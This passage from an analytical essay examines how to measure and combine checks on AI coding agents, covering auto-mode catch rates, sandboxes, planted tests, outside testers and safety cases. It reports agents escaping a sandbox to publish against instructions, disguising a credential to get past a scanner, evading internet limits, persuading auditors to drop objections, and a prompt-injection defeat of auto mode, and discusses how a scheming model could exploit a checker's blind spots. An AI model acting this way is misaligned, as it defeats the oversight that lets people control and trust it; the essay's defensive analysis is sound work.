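The person adds so little mainly because people missed 86% of the commands. Shared errors explain only a small part of it, since the pair would have caught 90.5% even if their errors had been completely independent. A second check has to be reasonably good and make different errors from the first.

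A more attentive person would raise the combined catch rate further. If a careful reviewer caught half of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, the combined rate would be about 94.5%. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The study measured people answering a stream of routine prompts, and a person who sees only a few important requests might pay much closer attention. The results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's advice that people should personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

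The design has other limits:

- The testers had nothing of their own to lose. People might take more care with their own files, although knowing that someone was evaluating them could also have made the testers more careful than usual.
- The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study says little about requests where the difficulty is deciding what the user authorised.
- Anthropic reports no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode. A check that refuses more commands will catch more of the dangerous ones, and it may also stop more harmless work.
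- Anthropic doesn't say how many different dangerous commands it used. If many testers saw the same few, 1,053 results contain less information about auto mode than the number suggests.

Anthropic sells the product that did better, so an independent repeat would be valuable. But auto mode caught more than six times as many commands as the testers did, and none of these limits is likely to explain a gap that large. The 0.6-point gain from adding a person is much less certain because it comes from only six commands.

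### Who can overrule whom

The combined catch rate of 89.6% applies only if either check can stop a command. A nuclear plant's protection system can work this way, with two separate channels that can each shut down the reactor whatever the other one does. The alternative is to block an action only if both checks object. For the commands in Anthropic's study, the two rules give very different results:

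| Rule | Dangerous commands blocked | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Person alone | 143 | 86.4% |
| Auto mode alone | 937 | 11.0% |
| Block if either objects | 943 | 10.4% |
| Block only if both object | 137 | 87.0% |

Requiring both to object always lets through at least as many dangerous actions as the worse check would alone, because each check can excuse an action that the other would have stopped. The miss rate is

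A's miss rate + B's miss rate − joint miss rate.

A developer might adopt this rule without noticing, by building a product that shows the user every action the checker blocks and runs it if the user clicks "allow". The product then stops an action only if the checker and the user both object. If users approved blocked commands as readily as the testers approved ordinary prompts, 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked would still run. People would probably take more care over a rare warning than over a routine prompt, but the study didn't test this.

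Blocking an action only when both checks flag it reduces false alarms. Claude Code's two-stage checker works this way. Its second stage removed most of the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through.

A robotics experiment in *ReAP* (2026) shows both sides of the choice with a single set of data. Two monitors watched 150 runs of a robot-control model, half of which failed. One monitor looked for visible signs of failure, and the other predicted failure from the robot's planned actions:

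| Rule | Failures caught (of 75) | False alarms (of 75 successful runs) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Predictor alone | 58 | 13 |
| Detector alone | 45 | 14 |
| Alarm if either objects | 62 | 21 |
| Alarm only if both object | 41 | 6 |

The two monitors missed 13 of the same failures, about twice the 7 expected if their misses were independent. Compared with the predictor alone, letting either monitor raise the alarm caught 4 more failures and added 8 false alarms. That is worthwhile only if a missed failure is at least twice as bad as a false alarm. Requiring both monitors to agree avoided 7 of the predictor's false alarms but missed 17 failures that the predictor had caught.

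With three or more checks, a developer can also take a majority vote, but this does little for cases that most of the checks get wrong. In the earlier example with easy and hard actions, a vote among three checks lets an action through if at least two of them miss it. The vote misses 9.8% of dangerous actions, compared with 10.8% for one check and 7.3% for three checks when any one of them can block. On the hard actions alone, voting raises the miss rate from 90% to 97%, because a check that gets the answer right is usually outvoted. Adding more voters would raise the overall miss rate towards 10%, because the vote would go wrong on almost every hard action.

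*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from measured correlations between openly available models from different families. In its model, if each voter is right 80% of the time, even a committee with unlimited voters would have an error rate between 21% and 90% of a single voter's.

A rule for combining checks can also consider what evidence each check read. Zanolini compared ordinary vote counting with a rule that approves a payment only if the monitors approving it have together read at least two separate sources of evidence. At the same level of safety, the second rule wrongly blocked 0.9% of correct payments, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. The second rule suits payments because independent records exist, such as an invoice and the company's own list of suppliers. For an instruction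 such as "clean up old branches", the conversation itself may be the only record of what the user authorised.

### When a further check pays

If either check can block, a second one is worth adding when the harm it prevents outweighs the work it disrupts and the cost of running it:

A second check is worth adding when:

(dangerous actions only the new check stops × cost of a miss) > (extra harmless actions blocked × cost of a false alarm) + running cost.

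The first term depends on the dangerous actions that the existing check misses, so the new check's overall catch rate can be very misleading. To put numbers on this, take the example with easy and hard actions again, and suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous. Assume also that each new check blocks another 40 harmless actions, and ignore the running cost:

| Check added | Extra dangerous actions stopped, per 10,000 | Worth adding if a miss costs more than |
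|---|---:|---:|
| First | 8.9 | about 4.5 false alarms |
| Second | 0.27 | about 150 false alarms |
| Third | 0.08 | about 470 false alarms |

Someone who assumed the two checks were independent would expect the second to stop 0.96 dangerous actions rather than 0.27, and would think it worth adding if a miss were more than about 42 times as bad as a false alarm. Because the threshold rises so steeply, a developer can reserve the second check for the most damaging kinds of action, which also keeps the running cost down.

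Improving the first check on the hard actions may be more efficient than adding more checks. If better information cut its miss rate on those actions from 90% to 45%, it would miss 6.3% of dangerous actions overall. Four of the original checks, any of which could block an action, would miss 6.6%. In the branch session, the useful information might be the list of branches that the agent's text pattern matched and the names of the people working on them. A second check also doesn't help with actions that fixed rules let run unchecked, because a model placed behind the same rules won't receive them either.

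To find out what a new check would add, a developer can collect dangerous actions that the existing check missed and count how many the new one catches. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports this kind of count for four ways of finding problems in agents' runs. A rule checker flagged 95 runs that no other method flagged, while the other three methods each had between 5 and 7 such runs. Dropping one of those three would have lost few flagged runs, although a flag isn't proof that something went wrong. The developer also has to run the new check on harmless actions to count the extra false alarms it raises.

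Collecting enough of the first check's misses is the difficult part. Anthropic's set of 52 real overeager actions contained only 9 that its checker missed. If a second check caught 3 of those 9, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate on such misses would run from about 12% to 65%. To collect 100 misses from a checker that misses one dangerous action in ten, a developer would need about 1,000 labelled dangerous actions.

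## Checks on the checker that do not rely on another model

A second model tends to miss many of the actions the first missed, and the regress objection applies equally to both. A developer can also use fixed rules, human reviewers, planted tests and outside testers. Each of these also requires some trust, but not in another model's verdict.

### Rules that a program enforces

A program can apply a fixed rule without interpreting the user's request, so it can't misread the request. Claude Code has allow rules, deny rules, and ask rules, which require a person's approval. It looks for a matching deny rule first, then an ask rule, then an allow rule. As Anthropic points out, the program, not the model, enforces these rules, so the agent can't avoid them by arguing.

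A deny rule for a whole tool removes that tool from the agent's view. A deny rule for a command is weaker because it compares text, and the same action can often be written as a different command. Anthropic says such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". It is useful against an overeager agent, which usually writes the command in the ordinary way, but is a poor defence against an attacker.

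Claude Code does not automatically approve certain actions in any mode, even with the checks off. These include actions that match an ask rule, and commands to delete the user's home folder, the folder the agent is working in or the root folder that contains everything else. In auto mode, the program denies such a deletion if nobody answers the prompt within two minutes. Anthropic warns that the deletion check can also miss some commands. A recent version lets users turn off the deletion prompt when they run without other checks.

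A sandbox gives a firmer guarantee because it doesn't depend on how the agent words a command. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, the operating system applies the limits to the running process, so they hold whatever the model chose to run. The default settings, as of June 2026, left several gaps for an administrator to close:

- The sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start. The agent's file-editing tools and outside tools run without it, unless the user puts the whole of Claude Code inside a container or similar enclosure, as Anthropic explains elsewhere.
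- Commands can read most of the computer, including stored login keys.
- The network filter looks at the name of the site and not at what the agent sends. An agent with access to a public code-sharing site could send anything there.
- If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands anyway. A setting makes it refuse to start instead.

None of these rules can make an exception for actions the user asked for. In the session where a user wrote "clean up old branches", a deny rule on upload commands would normally have stopped the deletion, but it would also have stopped ordinary uploads. An ask rule would have brought back the prompts that people stop reading. It is better to put the rule on the shared server, which can block the deletion of protected branches however the agent words the command. The team still has to decide in advance which branches to protect,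 and the server can't detect when somebody really does want a protected branch deleted.

Someone relying on fixed rules still has to trust the operating system, the server and whoever wrote the settings. But they can test all of these without a model, by attempting a forbidden action and confirming that it fails. For any harm that a rule can describe, no further checker is needed. OpenAI (2026) uses such rules for its own staff. Administrators set limits that users can't override, and the network policy blocks some sites outright.

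### Making mistakes reversible

A backup reduces the damage from a dangerous action that the checker misses, though it doesn't stop the action. In an earlier example, a second check stopped 4 dangerous actions in every 10,000 and saved $200,000, because each would have caused $50,000 of damage. If a backup reduces the damage to $500 per action, the same check saves only $2,000. There is then less reason to add another check above the checker, even though it is as fallible as before.

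Claude Code's built-in undo feature saves the state of the code before each user message, but Anthropic says it tracks only changes made with the agent's file-editing tools. It can't undo changes made by shell commands, and it usually can't undo a subagent's edits. Anthropic tells users to keep using version control for permanent history.

Undo wouldn't bring back branches deleted from a shared server either, but version control would if a colleague still had a copy of each branch. A team that depends on recovery should therefore keep a copy that the agent has no permission to delete, and should occasionally test it by restoring something from it. The age of the copy matters too, since restoring a database from a nightly backup can still lose a day's orders.

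Backups are a good remedy when an agent deletes data, but they can't undo a leak. If an agent publishes a password, the team can replace it, but if the agent publishes a customer's medical records, the team can't recall them. Guarding against leaks requires limits on what the agent can read and where it can send data.

### People reviewing a sample

In March 2026 OpenAI published results from monitoring the coding agents its employees use. The monitor runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviews what each agent saw, did and reasoned. It covers 99.9% of the company's internal coding traffic, and more serious cases go to a person within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of trajectories, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none of the highest severity. It also flagged every case that employees had reported independently.

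The employees' reports are the best evidence here about the miss rate, because people found those cases without the monitor's help. Suppose there were 40 such cases. A monitor that misses 7% of them would catch all 40 only about 5% of the time (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.05), so catching all 40 would put the miss rate for such cases below about 7% with 95% confidence.

That limit applies only to the kind of case people notice, which may also be the kind a model finds easy. In the earlier example, a monitor misses 2% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, or 10.8% overall. If employees notice 10% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, only about 1 in 90 of their reports concerns a hard case. The monitor would then miss about 3% of the reported cases and have a 30% chance of catching all 40, even though it misses more than a tenth of all bad cases.

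The absence of alerts at the highest level is even harder to interpret, because either no agent did anything that serious or the monitor failed to recognise it. Someone would have to test the monitor on known cases of that severity to find out whether it recognises them.

How many alerts people can read depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. The table assumes 10 million harmless trajectories a year, ten minutes to review an alert and 1,700 working hours per reviewer:

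| False-alarm rate | False alerts per year | Hours of review | Full-time reviewers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5% | 500,000 | 83,333 | 49 |
| 1% | 100,000 | 16,667 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1,667 | 1 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 167 | 0.1 |

OpenAI's moderate alerts came from at most about 1 trajectory in 10,000, so one person spending ten minutes on each could read all of them in about a month. If the monitor had a false-alarm rate of 1%, reading the alerts in the same time would take about 100 people.

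Reading alerts can only reveal false alarms. To find misses, people also have to read trajectories that the monitor didn't flag, and sampling these purely at random takes a lot of work. To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged trajectories contains a serious problem, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 of them and find no serious problems, which would take one person roughly three years.

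A fixed rule can make the sample more efficient. Suppose that 1% of unflagged trajectories touch a production system, and that only those can contain a serious problem. Then 300 clean reviews from that group, which would take 50 hours, would show that fewer than 1 in 100 trajectories in the group is bad, or fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all unflagged trajectories. This works only if the rule picks out the right trajectories, so reviewers should still read a few of the others.

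Human reviewers also make mistakes. If they recognise only half of the serious problems in what they read, the true limit is about twice the calculated one. The regress therefore doesn't end with them, but their errors only distort a measured rate, as mistaken labels in a test do. The developer can estimate how often reviewers make mistakes by adding cases with known answers to their queue.

### Building planted tests

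Like the owner in Rahman's contract, a tester has to know the right answer in advance. For an AI checker, one way to manage this is to edit a recorded session:

1. Choose a session in which the user clearly authorised a risky action.
2. Leave the action unchanged but replace the user's message with a vague one, as in the pair of branch sessions suggested earlier. The checker should now block the action.
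3. Keep the original session as a harmless twin.
4. Have a program record the verdict instead of carrying out the action, so that a miss does no damage.
5. Store the list of planted cases where neither the checker nor the people reviewing its alerts can read it.
6. Mix the edited sessions with untouched ones and ask someone to pick out the edited ones. If they do much better than guessing, the edits are too obvious.

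The number of tests depends on how precise the result has to be. For a miss rate *p* and a margin of error *d* either side, a developer needs roughly

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

For a checker that misses about 10% of dangerous actions, this gives:

| Margin of error | Dangerous cases needed |
|---:|---:|
| 5 percentage points | 140 |
| 3 percentage points | 380 |
| 2 percentage points | 860 |
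| 1 percentage point | 3,460 |

These numbers are for one kind of danger, so a developer who wants separate miss rates for leaks and unauthorised deletions needs that many cases of each. If an update raised the miss rate from 10% to 20%, the developer would need about 200 tests before the update and 200 after it for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

A developer can run most of these tests in a batch, because a model can judge a recorded session at any time. Batch tests measure how well the checker judges what it receives. Planting a few tests in live traffic is still worthwhile, because only a live test can reveal that a new allow rule or a broken connection has stopped actions from reaching the checker.

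The developer doesn't need another model to evaluate the checker on the kinds of cases in the tests. The developer still has to trust the people who write the cases to keep them secret and realistic, and the score provides little evidence of how well the checker handles dangers that nobody thought to include.

### What airports have learned from false threats

Airports have long used a version of this method, called threat image projection. The X-ray system adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the scan of a real passenger's bag, records whether the screener catches it, and then shows the screener that it was a test. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

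The false threats don't always look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 of these images from their own airport. They judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic scenario. For example, a gun might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie in plain view on top of a small purse.

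Screeners at this airport caught 88% of the false threats on average. If they caught all of the unrealistic ones, which made up 34% of the total, they caught only (0.88 − 0.34) / 0.66 = 82% of the rest, and their miss rate on realistic threats would be 18% instead of 12%. That is the most the unrealistic threats could have inflated the score. The actual effect is unknown because the researchers didn't measure whether screeners caught unrealistic threats more often. A planted command that has nothing to do with the rest of an agent's session could inflate a checker's score in the same way.

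The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ran the same system. According to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), TSA may replace images that nearly every screener recognises, and it re-examines those that screeners often miss in case they are unrealistically hard. Developers could maintain their test cases in the same way. They should also keep some cases unchanged, because otherwise a checker could appear to have got worse when the tests had only become harder.

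GAO also found that some of the tests weren't running. Nearly 14% of airports reported no results in the 2013 fiscal year, and TSA had turned off the testing feature on some new X-ray machines because of software problems. A developer therefore needs an alarm for missing results as well as bad ones.

Planted tests can also make people more attentive. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T among Ls when only 10% of the displays contained one. People tend to miss more targets when they are rare, but the students found more of them when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always had a T. In another experiment with two possible targets, the benefit depended on how often each target appeared in the extra displays.

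Reading agents' logs is a different task from finding letters, so the result may not carry over. If it does, planting leaks in the human reviewers' queue would make them better at spotting leaks but not unauthorised deletions. Planted tests wouldn't make a model more attentive if it starts each review in a new conversation, so they would only measure how well it reviews.

### Outside testers

A developer that writes its own tests may unintentionally make them too easy. GAO's *TSA Covert Testing* describes how TSA found this problem in tests where airport staff had someone try to carry a prohibited item past the screeners. When a contractor repeated the same tests, the screeners did worse. TSA blamed this partly on local staff having trouble keeping their tests secret. It then told airports not to recruit testers from the airport being tested, and created a headquarters team to repeat some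 of the tests and compare the catch rates.

Outsiders can show that a developer's reported miss rate is too low by repeating a small part of its testing. Suppose the developer reports a miss rate of 10%, but outsiders write 100 new cases of the same kind and the checker misses 25. The 95% confidence interval for that result is about 17% to 34%, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference.

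Outsiders should also choose what to test. TSA's risk assessment for 2016 listed 20 possible attacks through the faster lanes for pre-approved travellers. GAO found that only 1 of the 30 scenarios in the following year's covert tests used those lanes, because the officials who chose the scenarios relied mainly on their own judgement about which procedures screeners often got wrong. A developer could make the same mistake by testing its checker only on dangers it has already written rules for.

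Results can be much worse when testers are free to plan a whole attack. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from TSA's parent department got past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. This is compatible with the 88% catch rate for false X-ray images, because the undercover teams were in a different country and were trying to beat the whole checkpoint, including the pat-downs.

Someone who commissions an outside test of an AI checker could follow this procedure:

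1. Give the testers a list of the harms that matter, and let them write the cases without showing them to the developer.
2. Fix the version and settings of the product, and have the testers run all of it, including the rules that decide which actions the checker sees.
3. Ask for the results on dangerous cases and on their harmless twins, with the number of cases of each.
4. Give the developer some of the failures to fix and hold back the rest for a second test, much as Apollo Research did with Anthropic's checker.
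5. Replace any case that the developer has seen.

If the checker runs on the developer's servers, every held-out case passes through them, so the testers have to trust the developer not to study or train on the cases. Buyers have to trust the testers to be competent and not to favour whoever pays them. Buyers can ask another group to repeat the test, and someone could then ask who checks that group. That question matters much less, because a bad test misleads a buyer about the checker but doesn't itself approve any action.

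Outside testing also achieves little unless somebody acts on the results. In *Frustrated Travelers* (2016), Roth, the inspector general for TSA's parent department, told a Senate committee that his office had carried out eight covert audits of airport screening since 2004. According to CBS News' *A security warning, buried* (2026), a more recent audit raised serious concerns about screening and then stalled inside the department. A contract for an outside test should therefore name who must respond to a failure and by when.

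### After an alert

A correct alert can still have no effect if the agent persuades the auditor to drop it, as sometimes happened in the Strange Loop Canon test of AI auditors. The auditor wrongly approved none of 25 cases when the audited system couldn't reply to its first verdict, but it dropped a correct objection in about 12% of cases when the system could reply.

The comparison between the two groups is weak because, with only 25 cases, the true rate without a reply could plausibly be as high as about 11%. The order of events is better evidence, because the auditor had raised the right objection before it read the reply. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish in place of evidence reduced the rate to 4%. The remaining failures were concentrated in cases where the audited system could see the auditor's full reasoning, which is another reason to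 tell an agent little about why the checker blocked it.

The blog post suggests a stricter rule. An auditor that objected because a condition was unproven may change its verdict only if the reply provides evidence for that condition, or if the auditor withdraws the condition and explains why. The post concedes that this may be too strict, since a new argument about old facts is sometimes right.

The rule is easier to apply to questions of authorisation, because only the user can supply the missing evidence. In the branch session, the objection would be that the user never mentioned the shared server. The agent might reply that the branches are old and their work is already in the main version. Both statements could be true and would make the deletion less harmful, but they wouldn't show that the user wanted it. A program can enforce the rule by keeping the action blocked until the user sends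 a new message. Anthropic says that in Claude Code, an approval given this way normally covers only one action.

People who review alerts may rely on another model's account of what the agent did. At OpenAI, an AI triage agent reads the logs behind a security alert, including the original request and the results of each action, and passes its analysis to the security team. This saves the team time, but anyone who reads only the analysis is relying on a model's judgement. The team can measure how reliable that judgement is by reading the original logs for a random sample of the alerts that the triage agent called harmless.

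## When a check gives false assurance

A developer can measure a checker carefully and still trust it too much. Dangerous actions may never reach the checker, and the developer may credit it with stopping attacks that the agent would have resisted anyway. Other problems arise after testing, when people use the agent differently, the developer updates the checker, or an attacker tries something new.

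### More autonomy can use up the gain

The number of dangerous actions that run depends on the agent as well as the checker:

dangerous actions that run = dangerous attempts × miss rate.

People adopt a checker largely so they can give agents longer tasks and stop watching them. Anthropic promotes auto mode as a way to leave its models running for hours. An agent that does more work will probably attempt more dangerous actions. If those attempts grow by the same factor as the miss rate falls, the user is no safer than before.

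In Anthropic's study, paid testers missed 86.4% of the dangerous commands and auto mode missed 11.0%. Attempts would have to grow 86.4 / 11.0 ≈ 7.9 times to cancel that gain. The margin is much smaller for someone who reads prompts more carefully than the testers did:

| Who approved actions before | Dangerous actions missed | Growth in attempts that cancels the gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody (checks off) | 100% | 9.1 times |
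| Testers after 50 or more prompts | about 95% | 8.6 times |
| Testers on average | 86.4% | 7.9 times |
| Fairly attentive user (assumed) | 50% | 4.5 times |
| Careful user (assumed) | 20% | 1.8 times |
| Very careful user (assumed) | 10% | None: the checker already misses more |

A careful user who switches to auto mode and starts running two agents instead of one would therefore end up slightly worse off. A smaller increase in dangerous attempts could have the same effect, because the commands in the study were clearly dangerous and auto mode may miss more of the less obvious ones. If it missed 17% of this user's dangerous actions, as it did with Anthropic's real overeager actions in March, an 18% increase in attempts would be enough to leave the user worse off.

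Anthropic reports that among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests. If dangerous attempts grew by the same amount, both the average tester and the careful user would still be safer with auto mode. But the 25% is weak evidence of how much dangerous attempts would grow, because an agent may take many more actions per pull request when nobody is there to redirect it, and the people who chose auto mode may have been more productive already.

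The damage from each miss can also grow, for example if a user trusts the checker enough to give the agent access to a production database. If attempts double and the average miss does four times as much damage, total harm returns to roughly what it was under the testers' approval.

A team can use the checker's blocks to estimate how often the agent attempts something dangerous. If people review a month of blocks and confirm that 89 stopped something dangerous, a checker with an 89% catch rate faced about 100 attempts and let about 11 through. For a baseline, the team can run the checker silently for a few weeks while people still approve actions by hand. Giving the agent wider access should be a separate decision from adopting the checker.

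### How extra safeguards can backfire

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), political scientist Scott Sagan examined whether more guards would make nuclear sites more secure. He analysed three ways that adding safeguards can backfire: overcompensation, social shirking and common-mode errors.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because a new safeguard makes them seem safe. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of a machine with a second limit detector. Its operators run it past the first limit because they expect the backup to catch any problem. A user makes the same mistake by giving an agent more access because a checker checks its actions.

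Shirking means that each person checks less thoroughly because others are checking too. Norman mentions NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers contributed to the failure, though a single crash can't establish that.

A person reviewing an AI agent's actions is likely to take less care because a model has already checked them. Suppose a reviewer misses 20% of dangerous actions when working alone but 70% when a model checks them first. If the model misses 11%, and its misses are independent of the reviewer's, both miss 0.11 × 0.70 = 7.7%. That is better than the reviewer alone, but more than three times the 0.11 × 0.20 = 2.2% that the team might have expected.

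If the checker misses 40%, it and the reviewers together miss 28%, so adding it has made the team less safe. In this example, that happens when the checker's miss rate is above 0.20 / 0.70, or about 29%. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions it judged in their maintenance tasks. A team doing similar work could become less safe by adding a checker if its careful reviewers then relaxed. The team could find out whether they had relaxed by planting tests in their queue before and after adding the checker.

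A common-mode error disables several safeguards at once. Norman's example is a DC-10 airliner whose redundant hydraulic lines all ran through one part of the fuselage, so an accident that destroyed that part disabled them all. Two checkers that misread the same vague request fail in a similar way. Sagan also warned, in a passage quoted by Farnam Street, that an extra component can itself cause everything to fail.

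Institutional Investor's *fail safe operations failing to be safe* gives his example of adding engines to an aircraft. More engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will explode and bring down the plane. Suppose, with invented numbers, that on each flight an engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in a million chance of exploding, and that the plane can fly on one engine:

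| Engines | All stop, per million flights | One explodes, per million flights | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 3 | 3.001 |
| 4 | almost 0 | 4 | 4 |

A checker can add risk as well as reduce it. It reads the agent's session, which may contain passwords, so its logs give an attacker another place to look for them. The developer can limit this risk by keeping secrets out of the logs. The developer should also switch the checker off to test whether the agent's actions then stop or run unchecked.

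Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible but not how common it is. Sagan's account is therefore a better reason to measure how well a second check works in use than to reject it.

A fourth problem, Norman adds, is that the most dedicated workers get around safeguards that keep them from finishing a job. For example, they prop open locked doors with waste baskets. Users who turned off their permission prompts did something similar, and agents can too.

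### When each step looks acceptable

OpenAI describes one such agent in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a model it had designed to work on its own for very long periods. Some employees were using it under monitoring. Earlier models usually gave up when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

In one evaluation, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It instead followed the benchmark's instructions, which were to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then published its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

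In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model, so the model disguised the credential to get past the scanner. It said so openly, both to the user and in its reasoning. Anthropic's action checker doesn't read the agent's prose or reasoning, so it would have missed that admission. This is a good reason to add a second monitor that reads both.

OpenAI's tests had not captured this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model. It then made four changes:

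- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session.
- It made it easier for users to inspect what the agent had done.

A trajectory monitor can detect what a series of steps is leading to, which a check on a single action may miss. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a session, the user decides whether the work continues, so the monitor is useless if the user always clicks "continue". A developer could require a second person's approval for the most serious alerts.

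OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of its misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low severity. It then restored limited access. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI gives no counts, and replaying known incidents doesn't test how well the monitor handles new kinds of misbehaviour.

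One of the monitor's misses also raises a question about how OpenAI judged severity. The model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out and did no harm. Graders should score a missed action by the harm it would normally have done. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi similarly argues that a developer should record an incident as soon as a model attempts something, even if the attempt fails.

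Monitors can also put too much weight on the outcome. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Crosley recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about twelve minutes later. A review then found other cases of outside access that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. When an attempt to reach the internet produced no useful information, the monitor had sometimes treated that as evidence that the attempt had failed.

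### Updates can make test results out of date

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI released a version of Codex with new instructions for its reviewer, and on 13 July it restored the old ones. In the release note, which Vaughan quotes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, OpenAI attributes the reversal to "a prompting regression", meaning that the new instructions had made the reviewer worse in some way.

Vaughan attributes the problem to false alarms on ordinary uploads, though the quoted note doesn't confirm this. If he is right, that may explain why the problem surfaced so quickly. An update that instead doubled the miss rate could go unnoticed for months.

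OpenAI released another version of the reviewer around the end of July. Codex users therefore had three versions under the same name within about a month, and a miss rate measured on one might not hold for the others. An update can make a checker better or worse, so an old miss rate can be too high or too low for the current version.

The remedy is to run the same cases through both versions before releasing the new one. This can detect much smaller changes than testing each version on separate cases. Suppose that a developer has 500 dangerous actions and gets these results:

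| | New version blocked | New version allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old version blocked | 438 | 12 |
| Old version allowed | 2 | 48 |

The old version missed 50 actions, or 10%, and the new one missed 60, or 12%. If these rates came from separate sets of 500 cases, a difference this large would arise by chance about 30% of the time. But both versions judged the same cases and disagreed on only 14, and the new version did worse on 12 of those. If each version were equally likely to do worse when they disagreed, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 1.3% of the time.

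The developer should also run the harmless twins through both versions to compare false alarms. Running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change without any update. The test is worth repeating after any change to the model, its instructions, the fixed rules or the program that reads the verdict. Users of another company's checker can run a smaller set of cases after each release.

### What a perfect score leaves open

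In July, three Claude models in auto mode each faced 720 prompt injection attempts, and none of the attempts succeeded. On 26 August, less than three weeks after Anthropic published that result, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that he had defeated auto mode in 3 or 4 of every 5 runs, in small samples. According to Crosley, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee, and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access.

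Both results can be true, because Rehberger's attack wasn't among the 72 scenarios in the earlier test. Even the cautious upper limit of about 4% on the success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test. An attacker can keep trying other kinds until one works and then use it repeatedly. If an attack succeeds in 3 of 5 runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is about 23% to 88%, and even 23% would be serious.

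Rehberger thinks Anthropic sent a mixed message by publishing a 0% success rate and then treating a working attack as outside what auto mode promises. Crosley considers Anthropic's reply honest but thinks the company should never have marketed the figure as a property of the product. The announcement did warn that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", but a reader who saw only the 0% could easily have taken it for a guarantee.

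Rehberger also found that a false alarm can make an attack worse. In a few runs, the agent noticed the compromise and tried to stop the malicious program, but the checker blocked the attempt. A false alarm can therefore do much more harm than a minute's delay. Someone outside the session needs to be able to shut down the agent's environment.

A developer can keep a fixed set of attacks for comparing versions, but needs new ones to estimate how well the checker will do against the next attacker. Every published score should include the date and the product version. Limits that don't depend on the checker are still necessary, because no test set can cover every attack.

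### A model that hides its intentions

Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as protection from scheming, in which a model strategically hides its intent. An average miss rate is misleading here because it is measured on dangerous actions that somebody else chose, while a scheming model would choose its own. If a checker misses 11% of dangerous actions and the model can tell which ones, the model could attempt only those and get all of them through.

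The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Crosley quotes, argues that having a model guard a sandbox is "just another version of the alignment problem", because people still have to trust a model. This incentive version of the regress objection is strongest here, because a low miss rate on honest mistakes isn't evidence that the checker would catch an agent that knows the checker's weaknesses, or that the checker has no goals of its own. Green also doubts that sandboxes are enough, since useful agents need information from outside.

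Evidence about the agent itself can help. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will assess four claims:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
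- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

Only the last claim is about monitoring. If the assessors find good evidence for the first three, they have less reason to expect the kind of attack a checker is least able to stop.

### What an assurance statement should contain

In some industries, a developer has to make a safety case for a system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

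On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

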